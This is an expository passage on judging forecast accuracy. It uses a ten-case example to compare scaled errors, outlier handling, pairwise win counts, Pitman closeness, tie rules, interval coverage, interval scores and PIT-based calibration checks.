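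If nobody can recover the right value, the analyst may have to exclude the case, and must then do so for every method. The M-competition's organisers left out a few series with average percentage errors above 1,000%, so the methods did not all have the same number of series. A rule like that removes a method's worst errors from its score. In the ten-case example, a rule that dropped every error above 50 would remove case 10 for Q and R but keep it for P. The RMSEs would then be 13.9 for P, 4.3 for Q and 8.5 for R. P would come last because it did best in the hardest case and was therefore the only method still scored on it.

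*Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) handles bad data more fairly by scoring forecasts on 20 clean observations and examining the effect of outliers in the test data separately. This is easy in a simulation, where the researchers know which observations are clean. With real data, someone has to decide which values are wrong, preferably without knowing which method the choice would favour.

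Differences of scale call for a common yardstick. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing each error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the same series in the past:

$$q = \frac{|e|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The history runs from $y_1$ to $y_T$. With $m=1$, the naive forecast repeats the last value, and with $m=12$, it repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. The average of $q$ is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). A MASE of 2 means the errors are, on average, twice as large as the naive forecast's past errors.

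Suppose the naive forecast's average error was 10 on one series and 1,000 on another. Method A has errors of 5 and 1,100, and method B has errors of 20 and 1,000. B has the lower MAE, 510 against 552.5, entirely because of the larger series. Dividing each error by the naive forecast's average error gives 0.5 and 1.1 for A, a MASE of 0.8, and 2 and 1 for B, a MASE of 1.5. A's error is 10% larger than B's on the larger series but only a quarter of B's on the smaller one, so most people would probably prefer A, which has the lower MASE.

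Scaled errors are now common. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) uses MASE as its only error measure because its monthly series differ so much in size. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical forecasting models, uses MASE as its main measure for point forecasts. It also divides its score for probabilistic forecasts by the MASE denominator, so a method like P can be scored on its distributions across many series without the largest series dominating the result.

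Dividing errors can create outliers as well as remove them. If a series hardly moved in the past, the denominator is tiny and an ordinary error becomes very large. Armstrong and Collopy divided each error by the random walk's error for the same forecast, which can easily be close to zero. For forecasts one quarter ahead, 4.1% of their ratios were below 0.01 or above 10. They replaced these ratios with the nearest limit, which is called Winsorizing. When they added up the errors over all the quarters ahead before dividing, only 0.7% of the ratios were outside those limits.

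Percentage errors also remove scale, but they are undefined when the outcome is zero, as it was in some months of the lubricant sales that Hyndman and Koehler examined. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses a symmetric version, which divides the error by the average of the outcome and the forecast and can't exceed 200%. This cap limits the effect of outliers but also obscures their size. A forecast ten times too high scores 164%, and one a thousand times too high scores just under 200%.

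Another option is to take logarithms. Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher who also commented on Armstrong and Collopy's study, pointed out that people who forecast market prices usually work with logs, which removes the problem of scale. Multiplying every price by a constant adds a constant to the logs, which cancels out of the error. Logs require positive values, and using them also affects which number P should report. For the lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and a mean of about 165, the forecast that minimises squared error in logs is 100.

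Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing each error by a naive forecast's average past error. This would not change the result in the ten-case example if all ten cases came from one series with one history, because every error would be divided by the same number and P would still have the lowest RMSE. The scale should come from something that none of the competing methods controls. If each error were divided by the width of P's interval, case 10 would count for less because P forecast more uncertainty there, but P could also make any other case count for less by giving it a wide interval.

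### When the extreme event was real

The remaining possibility is that case 10 was a real event, correctly recorded. Armstrong generally advises trimming extreme errors, possibly as far as using the median. Taylor objected that people in finance would consider trimming dubious, because market shocks are "a real phenomenon having important practical consequences". For example, a bank that ignored its worst days when choosing a forecasting method could choose one that bankrupts it.

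They disagree less than this suggests. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where outliers are the main interest, and he and Collopy accept that RMSE might suit forecasts of floods, power shortages or a weak company's cash flow, if scale isn't a problem. The remaining dispute is over what to do by default. Armstrong wants planners and decision makers, not forecasters, to work out what large errors cost. But a forecaster who reports only medians withholds the information they need to do so. Real extremes should therefore stay in the data, and at least one reported measure should be sensitive to them.

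It is still fair to ask how much one extreme case can prove. Suppose that the errors in cases 1 to 9 are typical of ordinary cases and that the errors in case 10 are typical of extreme ones. The average squared error in ordinary cases is 35.7 for P and 18.7 for Q, so Q gains 17 in each of them. In an extreme case, P gains 3,300. If a fraction $p$ of all cases are extreme, P has the lower expected squared error when

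$$3300\,p > 17\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be more than about 1 in 195. The same calculation for absolute error gives 1 in 19. P is therefore the better choice on RMSE even if extreme cases are much rarer than the one in ten of this sample, while on MAE the answer could easily go the other way. Ten cases can't settle how common such events are. The analyst has to look for evidence elsewhere, such as a longer history of outcomes, which doesn't require any forecasts.

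### Scoring only the extreme cases

People often judge forecasters on extreme events alone, which may seem sensible if those events are what matter. In *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, Lerch (2016) mentions the economists who gained a reputation for superior foresight because they had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the Italian scientists who were tried for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of the scientists in 2012, but they were acquitted on appeal.

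Always predicting disaster is a good strategy when forecasts are judged only on disasters. Lerch calls this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrates it with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance one third and random noise with variance two thirds. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always reports 0. An extremist also knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

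| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | Mean square error, all cases | MAE, top 5% of outcomes | Mean square error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, where it beats even a forecaster who knows everything that could be known in advance. Very high outcomes tend to occur when the noise is large and positive, so an honest forecast will look too low if these cases are selected afterwards. In this simulation, the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low on average in the selected cases. The extremist adds 2.5, which is too much, but its average error is still smaller than 1.4.

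Someone could exploit case 10 in the same way by adding 60 to every one of Q's forecasts. The new method would forecast 150 in case 10, where the outcome was 160, so its error would be 10, compared with P's 40. In each of the other nine cases, its error would be at least 54. P's success in case 10 is more impressive because P did not make huge errors in the other cases, but one can only see this by scoring all ten.

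Leaving out extreme outcomes causes the opposite bias. Dropping the highest ones favors forecasts that are a little too low and makes a method that gives proper weight to the chance of a disaster look too pessimistic. The RMSEs without case 10 show how much the result depends on that case, but they shouldn't replace the RMSEs for all ten.

Choosing the cases by something known before the outcome, such as an official storm warning, is safer. A forecaster who knows about the warning can't gain by exaggerating, because the honest mean still has the lowest expected squared error across all days with warnings. This answers a slightly different question, since warnings and storms don't always coincide. For probabilistic forecasts, Lerch recommends scores that count every case but give extra weight to the range of values that matters, such as very high wind speeds. He sees no obvious equivalent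 for point forecasts. Such a score could test how well P predicts extremes, but Q and R would first need distributions of their own.

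## What does the share of cases in which a method is closest show?

R is closest to the outcome in five of the ten cases, Q in three and P in two. Although R has the largest share, it doesn't beat either rival when the methods are compared in pairs. R is nearer than Q in cases 1 to 5 and further away in cases 6 to 10, so they tie at 5 to 5. R and P also tie at 5 to 5. The only clear winner in a pair is Q, which is nearer than P in eight of the ten cases.

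R leads the three-way count because Q and P split the other five cases. If the analyst drops P, Q becomes the closest in cases 9 and 10 and ties with R; dropping Q instead makes P tie with R. Elections have the same problem when two candidates split the vote.

The share closest and the pairwise share therefore measure different things, and some studies report both. *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, which compares forecasts for products that sell irregularly, calls the first Percentage Best and the second Percentage Better.

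### Near copies and unusual methods

Suppose someone enters a fourth method, a slightly adjusted copy of R, and it lands slightly nearer the outcome than R in three of the five cases where R was closest. The share of cases in which R is closest falls from 50% to 20%, and Q, still at 30%, now ties with the copy for first place. R's forecasts and its RMSE of 26.5 have not changed, and it still ties with both Q and P head to head. A team that enters several versions of its model can therefore lower each version's share, and a team whose rivals do so can come first without improving its own forecasts.

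This also makes it hard to say what share a method should get if it is no better than the rest. Brown, Nance and colleagues (2023), in *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches*, describe how the US National Hurricane Center chose experimental models to show its forecasters. For each past forecast of a storm's wind speed, they ranked an experimental model against the three best models already in use. They drew a line at 25%, the share of first places that each of the four models would get if the ranks were random.

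But equally accurate methods don't always get equal shares. If two of three equally accurate methods give almost identical forecasts and the third makes unrelated errors, the third will be closest in about half of the cases and furthest away in about half. The other two will split the cases in which the third isn't closest. A method can therefore beat the "random" line without being more accurate than the others, because its errors differ from theirs.

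For several forecast periods between 36 and 84 hours ahead, one of the experimental models, which Brown and colleagues call E2, came first in notably more than 25% of cases, but it also frequently came last. The Center rejected it as too inconsistent. This pattern may be partly due to similarity among E2's rivals, since two of the three established models combined statistics with weather-model output in broadly the same way. That similarity would not explain E2's largest errors, many of which were between 60 and 100 knots, while most of the unusually large errors of one established model were below 60. These errors seem a better reason for rejecting E2 than how often it came last.

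R is an extreme example of this, because it is furthest from the outcome in all five cases where it isn't closest. Reporting how often each method comes last as well as first would make this obvious.

Copies do not affect pairwise shares, but these shares do not show whether a method beat all its rivals in the same cases, which is why Brown and colleagues added the ranking. Suppose that, of ten cases, method A beats B only in cases 1 to 5 and beats C only in cases 6 to 10. A's pairwise record is 5 to 5 against both, the same as R's, but A is never the closest of the three.

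### Pitman's closeness criterion

Statisticians have studied the pairwise share since 1937, when E. J. G. Pitman proposed it for choosing between two ways of estimating an unknown quantity. Jafari Jozani, Balakrishnan and Davies (2012), in *Some Pitman Closeness Properties Pertinent to Symmetric Populations*, define the Pitman closeness of one estimator $\hat\theta_1$ relative to another, $\hat\theta_2$, as

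$$P\big(|\hat\theta_1-\theta| < |\hat\theta_2-\theta|\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. The first estimator is "Pitman closer" if this probability is at least one half whatever $\theta$ is, and above one half for at least one value of it. Replacing $\theta$ with the outcome and the estimators with forecasts gives the probability that the pairwise share estimates.

Wenzel (1998), in *Pitman-closeness as a measure to evaluate the equality of forecasts*, applied the criterion to forecasting and worked out how to weight several forecasts so that their combination does best on it. The best weights depend on how the forecast errors are distributed. If the errors are normal, these weights also minimise mean square error.

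A short calculation shows why the two measures agree in the normal case. Method A is nearer than method B when $e_A^2 - e_B^2$ is negative. This expression equals $(e_A-e_B)(e_A+e_B)$, so A is nearer exactly when the difference and the sum of the two errors have opposite signs. The covariance of the difference and the sum is $\sigma_A^2-\sigma_B^2$, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the errors. If the errors are jointly normal with a mean of zero and A's vary less, the covariance is negative, and opposite signs occur more than half of the time. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the probability that A is nearer is

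$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)^2-4\rho^2\sigma_A^2\sigma_B^2}}$$

Under these assumptions, the method with the lower RMSE always has the higher pairwise share in the long run. But the pairwise share is a poor measure of how much better that method is. If A's RMSE is 10% lower than B's, A is closer in 53% of cases when their errors are unrelated, 58% when the correlation is 0.9, and 70% when it is 0.99. Two methods that forecast the same cases from similar data often make highly correlated errors, so a pairwise share of 70% could reflect a small but steady advantage.

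If errors are not normally distributed, RMSE and the share of cases in which a method is closest can disagree even when neither method is biased. In one example, Jafari Jozani and colleagues compare an estimator whose errors are uniformly distributed between $-a$ and $a$ with one whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The first is Pitman closer only if $a$ is below about 1.47. With $a=1.6$, it has the lower RMSE, at 0.92 against 1, but is nearer the true value only 47% of the time. The second estimator is nearer more often because more of its errors are tiny. Its occasional very large errors raise its RMSE, but they make it the farther estimator in no more cases than moderate errors would.

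### Why the median does well head to head

If an analyst has to pick one number from P's distribution for a pairwise comparison, the median is the natural choice. Let $m$ be the median of the true distribution of the outcome $Y$, and let $x$ be any other fixed forecast, say a higher one. The median is nearer whenever the outcome falls below the point halfway between them. That point lies above $m$, so

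$$P\left(Y<\frac{m+x}{2}\right)\ \ge\ P(Y\le m)\ \ge\ \frac12$$

The same argument applies with the directions reversed if $x$ is below $m$, so no other fixed number can be closer to the outcome than the median more than half of the time.

In the lognormal example from earlier, the midpoint between the median (100) and the mean (about 165) is about 132. The outcome falls below this midpoint 61% of the time, so the median is closer to the outcome than the mean in 61% of cases, even though its RMSE is higher.

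If P's distributions were correct and P reported their medians, a method with no extra information would, on average, be closer to the outcome than P in at most half of the cases. Q was closer in 8 of the 10. Either Q uses information that P lacks, P's distributions are centred in the wrong places, or the result is due to chance, which is quite possible with only ten cases.

The guarantee covers only one rival at a time. Suppose one forecaster reports the median, 100, while two others report 99 and 101. The first is closest only when the outcome falls between 99.5 and 100.5, which happens in 0.4% of cases. The others are each closest in nearly 50% of cases. Compared with either rival alone, the median is still closer slightly more than half the time. Ranking the three by share closest would therefore put the best forecast last by a wide margin.

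### Forecasting next to a rival

A forecaster who knows a rival's forecast can be closest more often by choosing a number near it than by reporting the median. Suppose that the rival forecasts 165 in the lognormal example. A forecast of $x$ below 165 wins whenever the outcome is less than $(x+165)/2$, which becomes more likely as $x$ rises towards 165. Forecasting 164 wins in nearly every case in which the outcome is below 165, or about 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the median of 100.

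A forecast of 164 is hardly more accurate than one of 165 by any measure of error size. It is also a poor choice against other forecasters, since one who reports the median would be closer to the outcome 61% of the time.

*Optimal Strategies for Second Guessers* (Steele and Zidek, 1980) analyses contests in which each player's only aim is to come closer to unknown quantities than an opponent, and derives the best rules for the player who guesses second. Forecasting 164 is good play in such a contest, but in a comparison meant to find out who forecasts best, it is a misreport that improves the forecaster's score. RMSE does not have this weakness, because a forecaster's RMSE does not depend on what anyone else reports.

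An analyst can make this mistake even if no forecaster tries to cheat, because anyone evaluating P against old, published forecasts already has Q's numbers. Tuning P's single number to raise its pairwise share against Q could push that number towards Q's forecasts and away from P's own median. Fixing the rule for choosing P's number in advance, without reference to the rivals, prevents this. In a live competition, the organisers can collect all the forecasts before showing any of them.

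### Cycles

RMSE gives each method a number of its own, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Pairwise shares do not have to be consistent in this way. Suppose that three methods make these absolute errors in three cases:

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is closer than B in cases 1 and 2, B is closer than C in cases 1 and 3, and C is closer than A in cases 2 and 3. Each method beats one rival and loses to the other by two cases to one, so no ranking of the three fits all the results. The three methods score equally on the other measures, since each makes one error of 1, one of 2 and one of 3. If B's error in case 2 were 300 instead of 3, these pairwise results would not change, but B would be by far the worst on RMSE and MAE.

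Comparing every method with one benchmark gives each a single share, so the analyst can rank them without visible cycles, but the ranking can still contradict a direct comparison. If C is the benchmark, B ranks above A because B beats C in two of the three cases and A beats C in only one. Yet A beats B in two of the three. Readers therefore can't tell from a table of results against the random walk, like Armstrong and Collopy's Percent Better, which of two methods would win a direct comparison.

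### When two errors are nearly the same

The rule for ties can decide the result. Exact ties are common when people round the forecasts or outcomes, and an analyst may also want to treat very small differences as ties. The result of the comparison between Q and P depends on how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

| Largest difference that counts as a tie | Q nearer | P nearer | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
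| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Q is closest in 8 cases and P in 2, but Q is never closer by more than 3. If differences of up to 3 don't matter to the user, P leads 1 to 0.

The margin within which two errors count as tied should come from the use of the forecast or the precision of the data. Brown and colleagues counted wind speed errors within 1 knot of each other as tied, because the models forecast in steps of 1 knot, and ties were very rare. They also tried 5 knots, the precision of the official estimates of the actual wind speed. With that margin, one of the models that the Center accepted tied with one rival more often than either of them won at every forecast period. The same was true against another rival at most periods.

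The wider band looks more defensible as a measure of accuracy because the official estimate can be wrong. If the true wind speed was 97 knots and the official estimate is 95, a forecast of 94 has a measured error of 1 knot and a forecast of 98 has one of 3, although 98 was closer to the true speed. A band of 1 knot would count this as a win for the forecast of 94.

The analyst must also decide how to count ties. With a band of 2, Q has two wins, P has one and seven cases are tied. Q's share is 20% if ties stay in the total but count as wins for neither method, 67% if the analyst drops them, and 55% if each tie counts as half a win for both. METplus' *TC-Stat Tool*, free software for checking hurricane forecasts, doesn't count ties as wins for any model, so its percentages may not add up to 100. It also prints the number of ties, so readers can work out the alternatives. Nance, Biswas and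 colleagues (2014) ranked tied models at random in *Experimental Model Evaluations for Tropical Cyclone Forecasting*. This is fair on average, but repeating the analysis may give slightly different numbers.

### The case against counting wins, and for it

In their comparison of accuracy measures, Hyndman and Koehler left out those that count wins because rankings depend on how many methods are compared, and because neither rankings nor the percentage of wins against a benchmark measures the size of the errors.

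The first reason applies to the share closest but not to the pairwise share, which involves only two methods. The second applies to both, and the hurricane forecasters shared this concern. According to Nance and colleagues, they do not look favourably on a model that is slightly better most of the time but whose worst errors are much larger than those of existing models.

Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993), in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, attacked the criterion on more theoretical grounds. They considered cycles its most dramatic failure. They also objected that it depends on the joint distribution of the two estimators, meaning how their errors vary together as well as how large each one's errors tend to be. They argued that this can mislead someone looking for the best estimator. In the earlier calculation with normal errors, for example, the same 10% advantage in RMSE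 produced pairwise shares from 53% to 70%. They concluded that people should use Pitman closeness "very cautiously, if ever".

*Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D* (Yatracos, 2011) recounts the debate that followed and defends the criterion. The statistician C. R. Rao had changed the probabilities in one of Robert and colleagues' examples so that one estimator was closer with a probability of $1-10^{-23}$, although the other still had the lower expected loss. Rao suggested that a "shrewd businessman" might prefer the estimator that was almost always closer. He wanted closeness to be one of the criteria, except perhaps when the customer has a definite loss function.

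Rao's example is persuasive because nobody plans for something with a chance of one in $10^{23}$. It is much less persuasive for the shares typical of forecast comparisons. A businessman who chose Q over P because Q is closer 80% of the time would still want to know what happens in the other 20%.

Yatracos gives a more realistic example. To estimate the variance of a normal population from a sample of $n$ values, one can add up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divide by $n$ or by $n+1$. Dividing by $n+1$ always gives the lower mean square error, but dividing by $n$ gives the closer estimate in 76% of samples of five values and 59% of samples of 50. Yatracos concludes that some users would reasonably choose the estimate that is usually closer, especially as a few improbable extreme values can dominate the mean square error.

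For five values, dividing by $n$ raises the mean square error by only 8%, so his preference is understandable. But the figure of 76% exaggerates the advantage. Making the $n+1$ estimate just 0.1% larger brings it closer to the true value in even more samples, 80%, though the change is negligible. This happens because the $n+1$ estimate is usually too low, so almost any small increase brings it nearer. The same effect lets a forecast of 164 beat one of 165. When one forecast is always slightly higher than another, a high share of cases in which one of them is closer is weak evidence that the difference matters.

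Counting wins does have advantages, however. One huge error can change the result of only one case, so Q would still beat P 8 to 2 if a typing mistake raised Q's error in case 10 to 7,000. The count needs no common unit, so an analyst can combine series of very different sizes. This probably helps explain why Percent Better was so reliable in Armstrong and Collopy's tests. Most people also understand "nearer in eight cases out of ten" at once, which is not true of RMSE.

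Counting which method is closest can also make sense when the sizes of the differences are doubtful. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) discusses having a language model grade answers from 0 to 100. Small gaps on such a scale are hard to interpret and the scale can drift, so Sood argues that counting which answer wins can be worth the loss of information about size. Forecast errors in loaves or minutes don't have this problem, so ignoring their size needs another justification, such as suspect data or a contest in which the nearest guess takes the whole prize.

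Hyndman and Koehler are largely right that a count of wins shouldn't decide a comparison by itself, but leaving it out goes too far. Its main defect is that it ignores how much each side wins by, which is easy to fix by reporting the margins too.

| Pair | Cases in which each is nearer | Average margin when nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Q and P | Q 8, P 2 | Q 2.0, P 15.5 |
| Q and R | Q 5, R 5 | Q 8.4, R 2.2 |
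| P and R | P 5, R 5 | P 13.2, R 4.0 |

The pairwise share and the average margins together give the difference in MAE. Q is closer than P by an average of 2.0 in 80% of cases and farther off by an average of 15.5 in the other 20%. Its average gain is therefore $0.8\times2.0-0.2\times15.5=-1.5$, which matches the difference between P's MAE of 9.3 and Q's of 10.8. The table also shows that in both 5-to-5 ties R loses by far more than it wins by, so the tied methods are not equally accurate.

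*Improving Best Track Verification of Tropical Cyclones* (2023) similarly checks whether the pairwise share and the median absolute error rank methods in the same order as the MAE, because a few outliers can distort the MAE. For Q and P they don't, since P has the lower MAE but Q does better on the other two measures.

In a comparison like this one, the analyst should report P's pairwise share against each rival, along with the average margins or another measure of how large the differences were. If the analyst also reports the share of cases in which each method was closest, readers need to know how many methods were compared, which of them are versions of the same model, how ties were handled, and how many there were. In the ten-case example, the analyst would report that Q was nearer than P in eight cases, never by more than 3, that P was nearer in two, once by 30, and that there were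 no exact ties.

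## How should the width and calibration of the only intervals be judged and reported?

None of the comparisons so far has used P's 80% prediction intervals. Q and R gave no intervals, so the analyst can compare P's only with the outcomes.

The simplest check is coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Two of the ten outcomes fell outside P's intervals. In case 7 the error was 8 and the interval extended 7 either side, and in case 10 the error was 40 and the interval extended 30 either side. The other eight fell inside, counting case 5, which lay exactly on the edge. P's coverage is therefore 8 out of 10, which matches the stated 80%. Nine of the intervals are 14 wide and one is 60 wide, so the mean width is 18.6 and the median is 14.

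### Sharpness subject to calibration

Coverage and width mean little without each other. A forecaster who knows nothing can get 80% coverage by giving an interval from minus a billion to plus a billion in four cases out of five, and one that is certain to miss in the fifth. Narrow intervals are just as easy to produce if nobody checks them against the outcomes. In Baran and colleagues' Hungarian wind speed study, the uncorrected ensemble's 90% intervals averaged only 2.2 metres per second wide, but they contained just 55% of the observed speeds. After statistical correction, the intervals were about twice as wide and contained 90%.

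In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions or intervals are, regardless of the outcomes.

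Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise of the same average size. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part, while the climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes and forecasts it every time. The unfocused forecaster knows the predictable part but shifts half of the probability up or down at random. "Hamill's forecaster" gives each task at random to one of three students, one whose forecasts are always too high, one whose forecasts are always too low and one whose forecasts are always too wide.

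| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Coverage hardly distinguishes the four, but the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

With real forecasts, the sharpest method may not be the best calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues also compared three ways of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 90% intervals from their preferred method averaged 5.31 metres per second wide and covered 88.4% of outcomes. A standard time series model's intervals averaged 6.55 metres per second and covered 90.4%. Gneiting and colleagues ranked the method with narrower intervals first, partly because it had a lower CRPS. That seems reasonable, but an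 analyst can't determine from the principle alone how much calibration to give up for intervals a fifth narrower.

Average width can also mislead when widths vary a lot. In the same study, the simplest method's 50% intervals were narrower on average than the time series model's, but its 90% intervals were wider. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the spread of the widths. With ten cases, it is enough to give the mean and median and to point out the interval with a width of 60.

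### How little ten cases say about coverage

P's coverage of exactly 80% is weak evidence that its intervals are well calibrated, because intervals that cover only 60% of outcomes in the long run would contain at least 8 out of 10 about one time in six.

An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run coverage rates compatible with the result. For P, with 8 hits in 10, the range is about 44% to 97%. The probability of 8 or more hits is 2.5% at the lower limit, and the probability of 8 or fewer is 2.5% at the upper limit. If 80 out of 100 outcomes had fallen inside, the range would be about 71% to 87%. Estimating coverage to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 cases.

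These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, point out that a model that misses a regional fall in fertility will miss it in several countries at once. Ten countries in one region may then provide little more evidence about coverage than two or three unrelated ones.

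### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in a single number. Suppose that an interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Its score is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower interval score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the score to work by Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). Some researchers call it the Winkler score.

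For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome lies above the new end. This lowers the expected score as long as the outcome has more than a 10% chance of being that high. The best upper end therefore leaves 10% of the probability above it, and the best lower end leaves 10% below. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the interval that the analyst asked for.

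| Cases | Width | Distance missed by | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, 8 and 9 | 14 | 0 | 14 each |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 160 |

P's scores add up to 296, an average of 29.6. More than half of the total comes from case 10, so this measure can depend on one extreme case almost as much as RMSE does.

The interval score is less sensitive than coverage to whether an outcome lands just inside or just outside an interval. If P's intervals in cases 1 to 9 had extended 6 on either side instead of 7, P would have covered 7 of the ten outcomes, with an average score of 29.8. If they had extended 8 on either side, P would have covered 9 outcomes, with an average score of 30.4. Coverage differs considerably across the three widths, but the interval scores are nearly equal.

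Gneiting and Raftery also show that the narrowest intervals with correct coverage can be the wrong choice. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series that is much harder to predict at some times than at others, using three kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
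| Narrowest possible on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third kind reduces its mean width by shrinking to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest. P's interval missed the outcome in case 10. If that interval had been a single point, P would still have covered 8 of 10 outcomes, and its mean width would have fallen from 18.6 to 12.6. But its average interval score would have risen from 29.6 to 53.6.

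Some error measures for ranges ignore width. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (2025), which forecasts illegal border crossings on five routes into Europe, counts the error as zero if the outcome falls inside the forecast range and otherwise measures the distance to the nearest end. On this measure, P's errors would be 1 in case 7, 10 in case 10 and zero elsewhere, giving an MAE of 1.1. Q's MAE is 10.8, but Q gave no ranges, so its errors are measured from single points. P could reduce its error to zero by doubling the width of every interval.

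An interval score of 29.6 can be judged only against the score of another set of intervals on the same cases, because it is in the units of the outcome and depends on how hard the cases are to predict. One option is the range that held the middle 80% of past outcomes, which requires nothing from Q or R.

### Errors that overall coverage hides

P gives whole distributions, so the analyst can check more than one interval per case. The usual tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome:

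$$p_i = F_i(y_i)$$

Here $F_i(y)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome in case $i$ is $y$ or less. The baker's 80% interval ran from 170 to 240 loaves, so demand of 170 would have a PIT value of 0.1 and demand of 240 a value of 0.9. When the probabilities are right, a tenth of the values should fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat.

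Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, use 100,000 simulated outcomes to show how miscalibration changes the histogram's shape. If the forecast distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If the distributions are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are systematically too high or too low, it slopes to one side.

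A sloping histogram can reveal a bias that looks minor from coverage alone. In one example, the forecasts have the right spread but are half a standard deviation too high. Their 80% intervals would still cover about 75% of outcomes, but 22% would fall below the intervals and only 4% above. Even without a histogram, analysts can report the misses on each side separately. *Bayesian probabilistic projections of proportions with limited data* (2025), which projects where people obtain contraceptives, reports these along with errors, coverage and median widths. For every model it tested, more outcomes fell below the 95% intervals than above them.

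In the ten-case example, P's PIT values reveal a problem that its 80% intervals do not. Every value lies either between 0.04 and 0.18 or between 0.82 and 0.96. P's central 50% intervals would extend about 3.7 either side in cases 1 to 9 and 15.8 in case 10. P's errors were at least 5 in the first nine cases and 40 in the last, so these intervals would contain none of the ten outcomes. If P's distributions were right, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. Real errors would rarely be so similar in size, but this pattern in real data would be good evidence that the distributions put too much probability near their centres. Ten cases are too few to establish that a forecast is good, but they are sometimes enough to reveal a fault like this one.

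Tests on larger samples can detect smaller calibration errors. The corrected Hungarian forecasts had nearly perfect coverage at both levels Baran and colleagues reported, but a formal test still rejected a flat PIT histogram, with p-values of about 0.02 for both versions of the correction.

Overall coverage can also be right because coverage is too high in some groups and too low in others. Ciganda and colleagues compared a neural network with BayesTFR, the model behind the United Nations' fertility projections. They forecast 15 years ahead from 1995, 2000 and 2006 for 144 countries and territories. Both models' overall coverage was close to the stated levels. But where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of outcomes fell below BayesTFR's 80% intervals, almost twice the expected 10%. In the last five forecast years, those intervals covered only about 63% of outcomes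 in this group.

Ciganda and colleagues grouped the countries by their fertility at the start of the forecast. Grouping by the eventual outcome would have made even perfect intervals seem to fail in the group with the highest outcomes, because that group would contain a disproportionate share of the countries that ended up above their intervals. The groups also have to be large enough. P's zero coverage of extreme cases, for example, is based on a single case.

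### How a useless forecast can pass a calibration test

A flat PIT histogram does not prove that forecasts are good. All four forecasters in the 2007 simulation had nearly flat histograms. Even the one whose students were wrong every time had one, because the students' errors cancelled out.

*A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) describes a forecast that can pass such tests on practically any data. Before each outcome, the forecaster draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, then assigns probability $u$ to an impossibly low value and $1-u$ to an impossibly high one. The real outcome always falls between the two, so its PIT value is always $u$. Because the random numbers are evenly spread, the PIT histogram is flat even though the forecast contains no information about the outcome.

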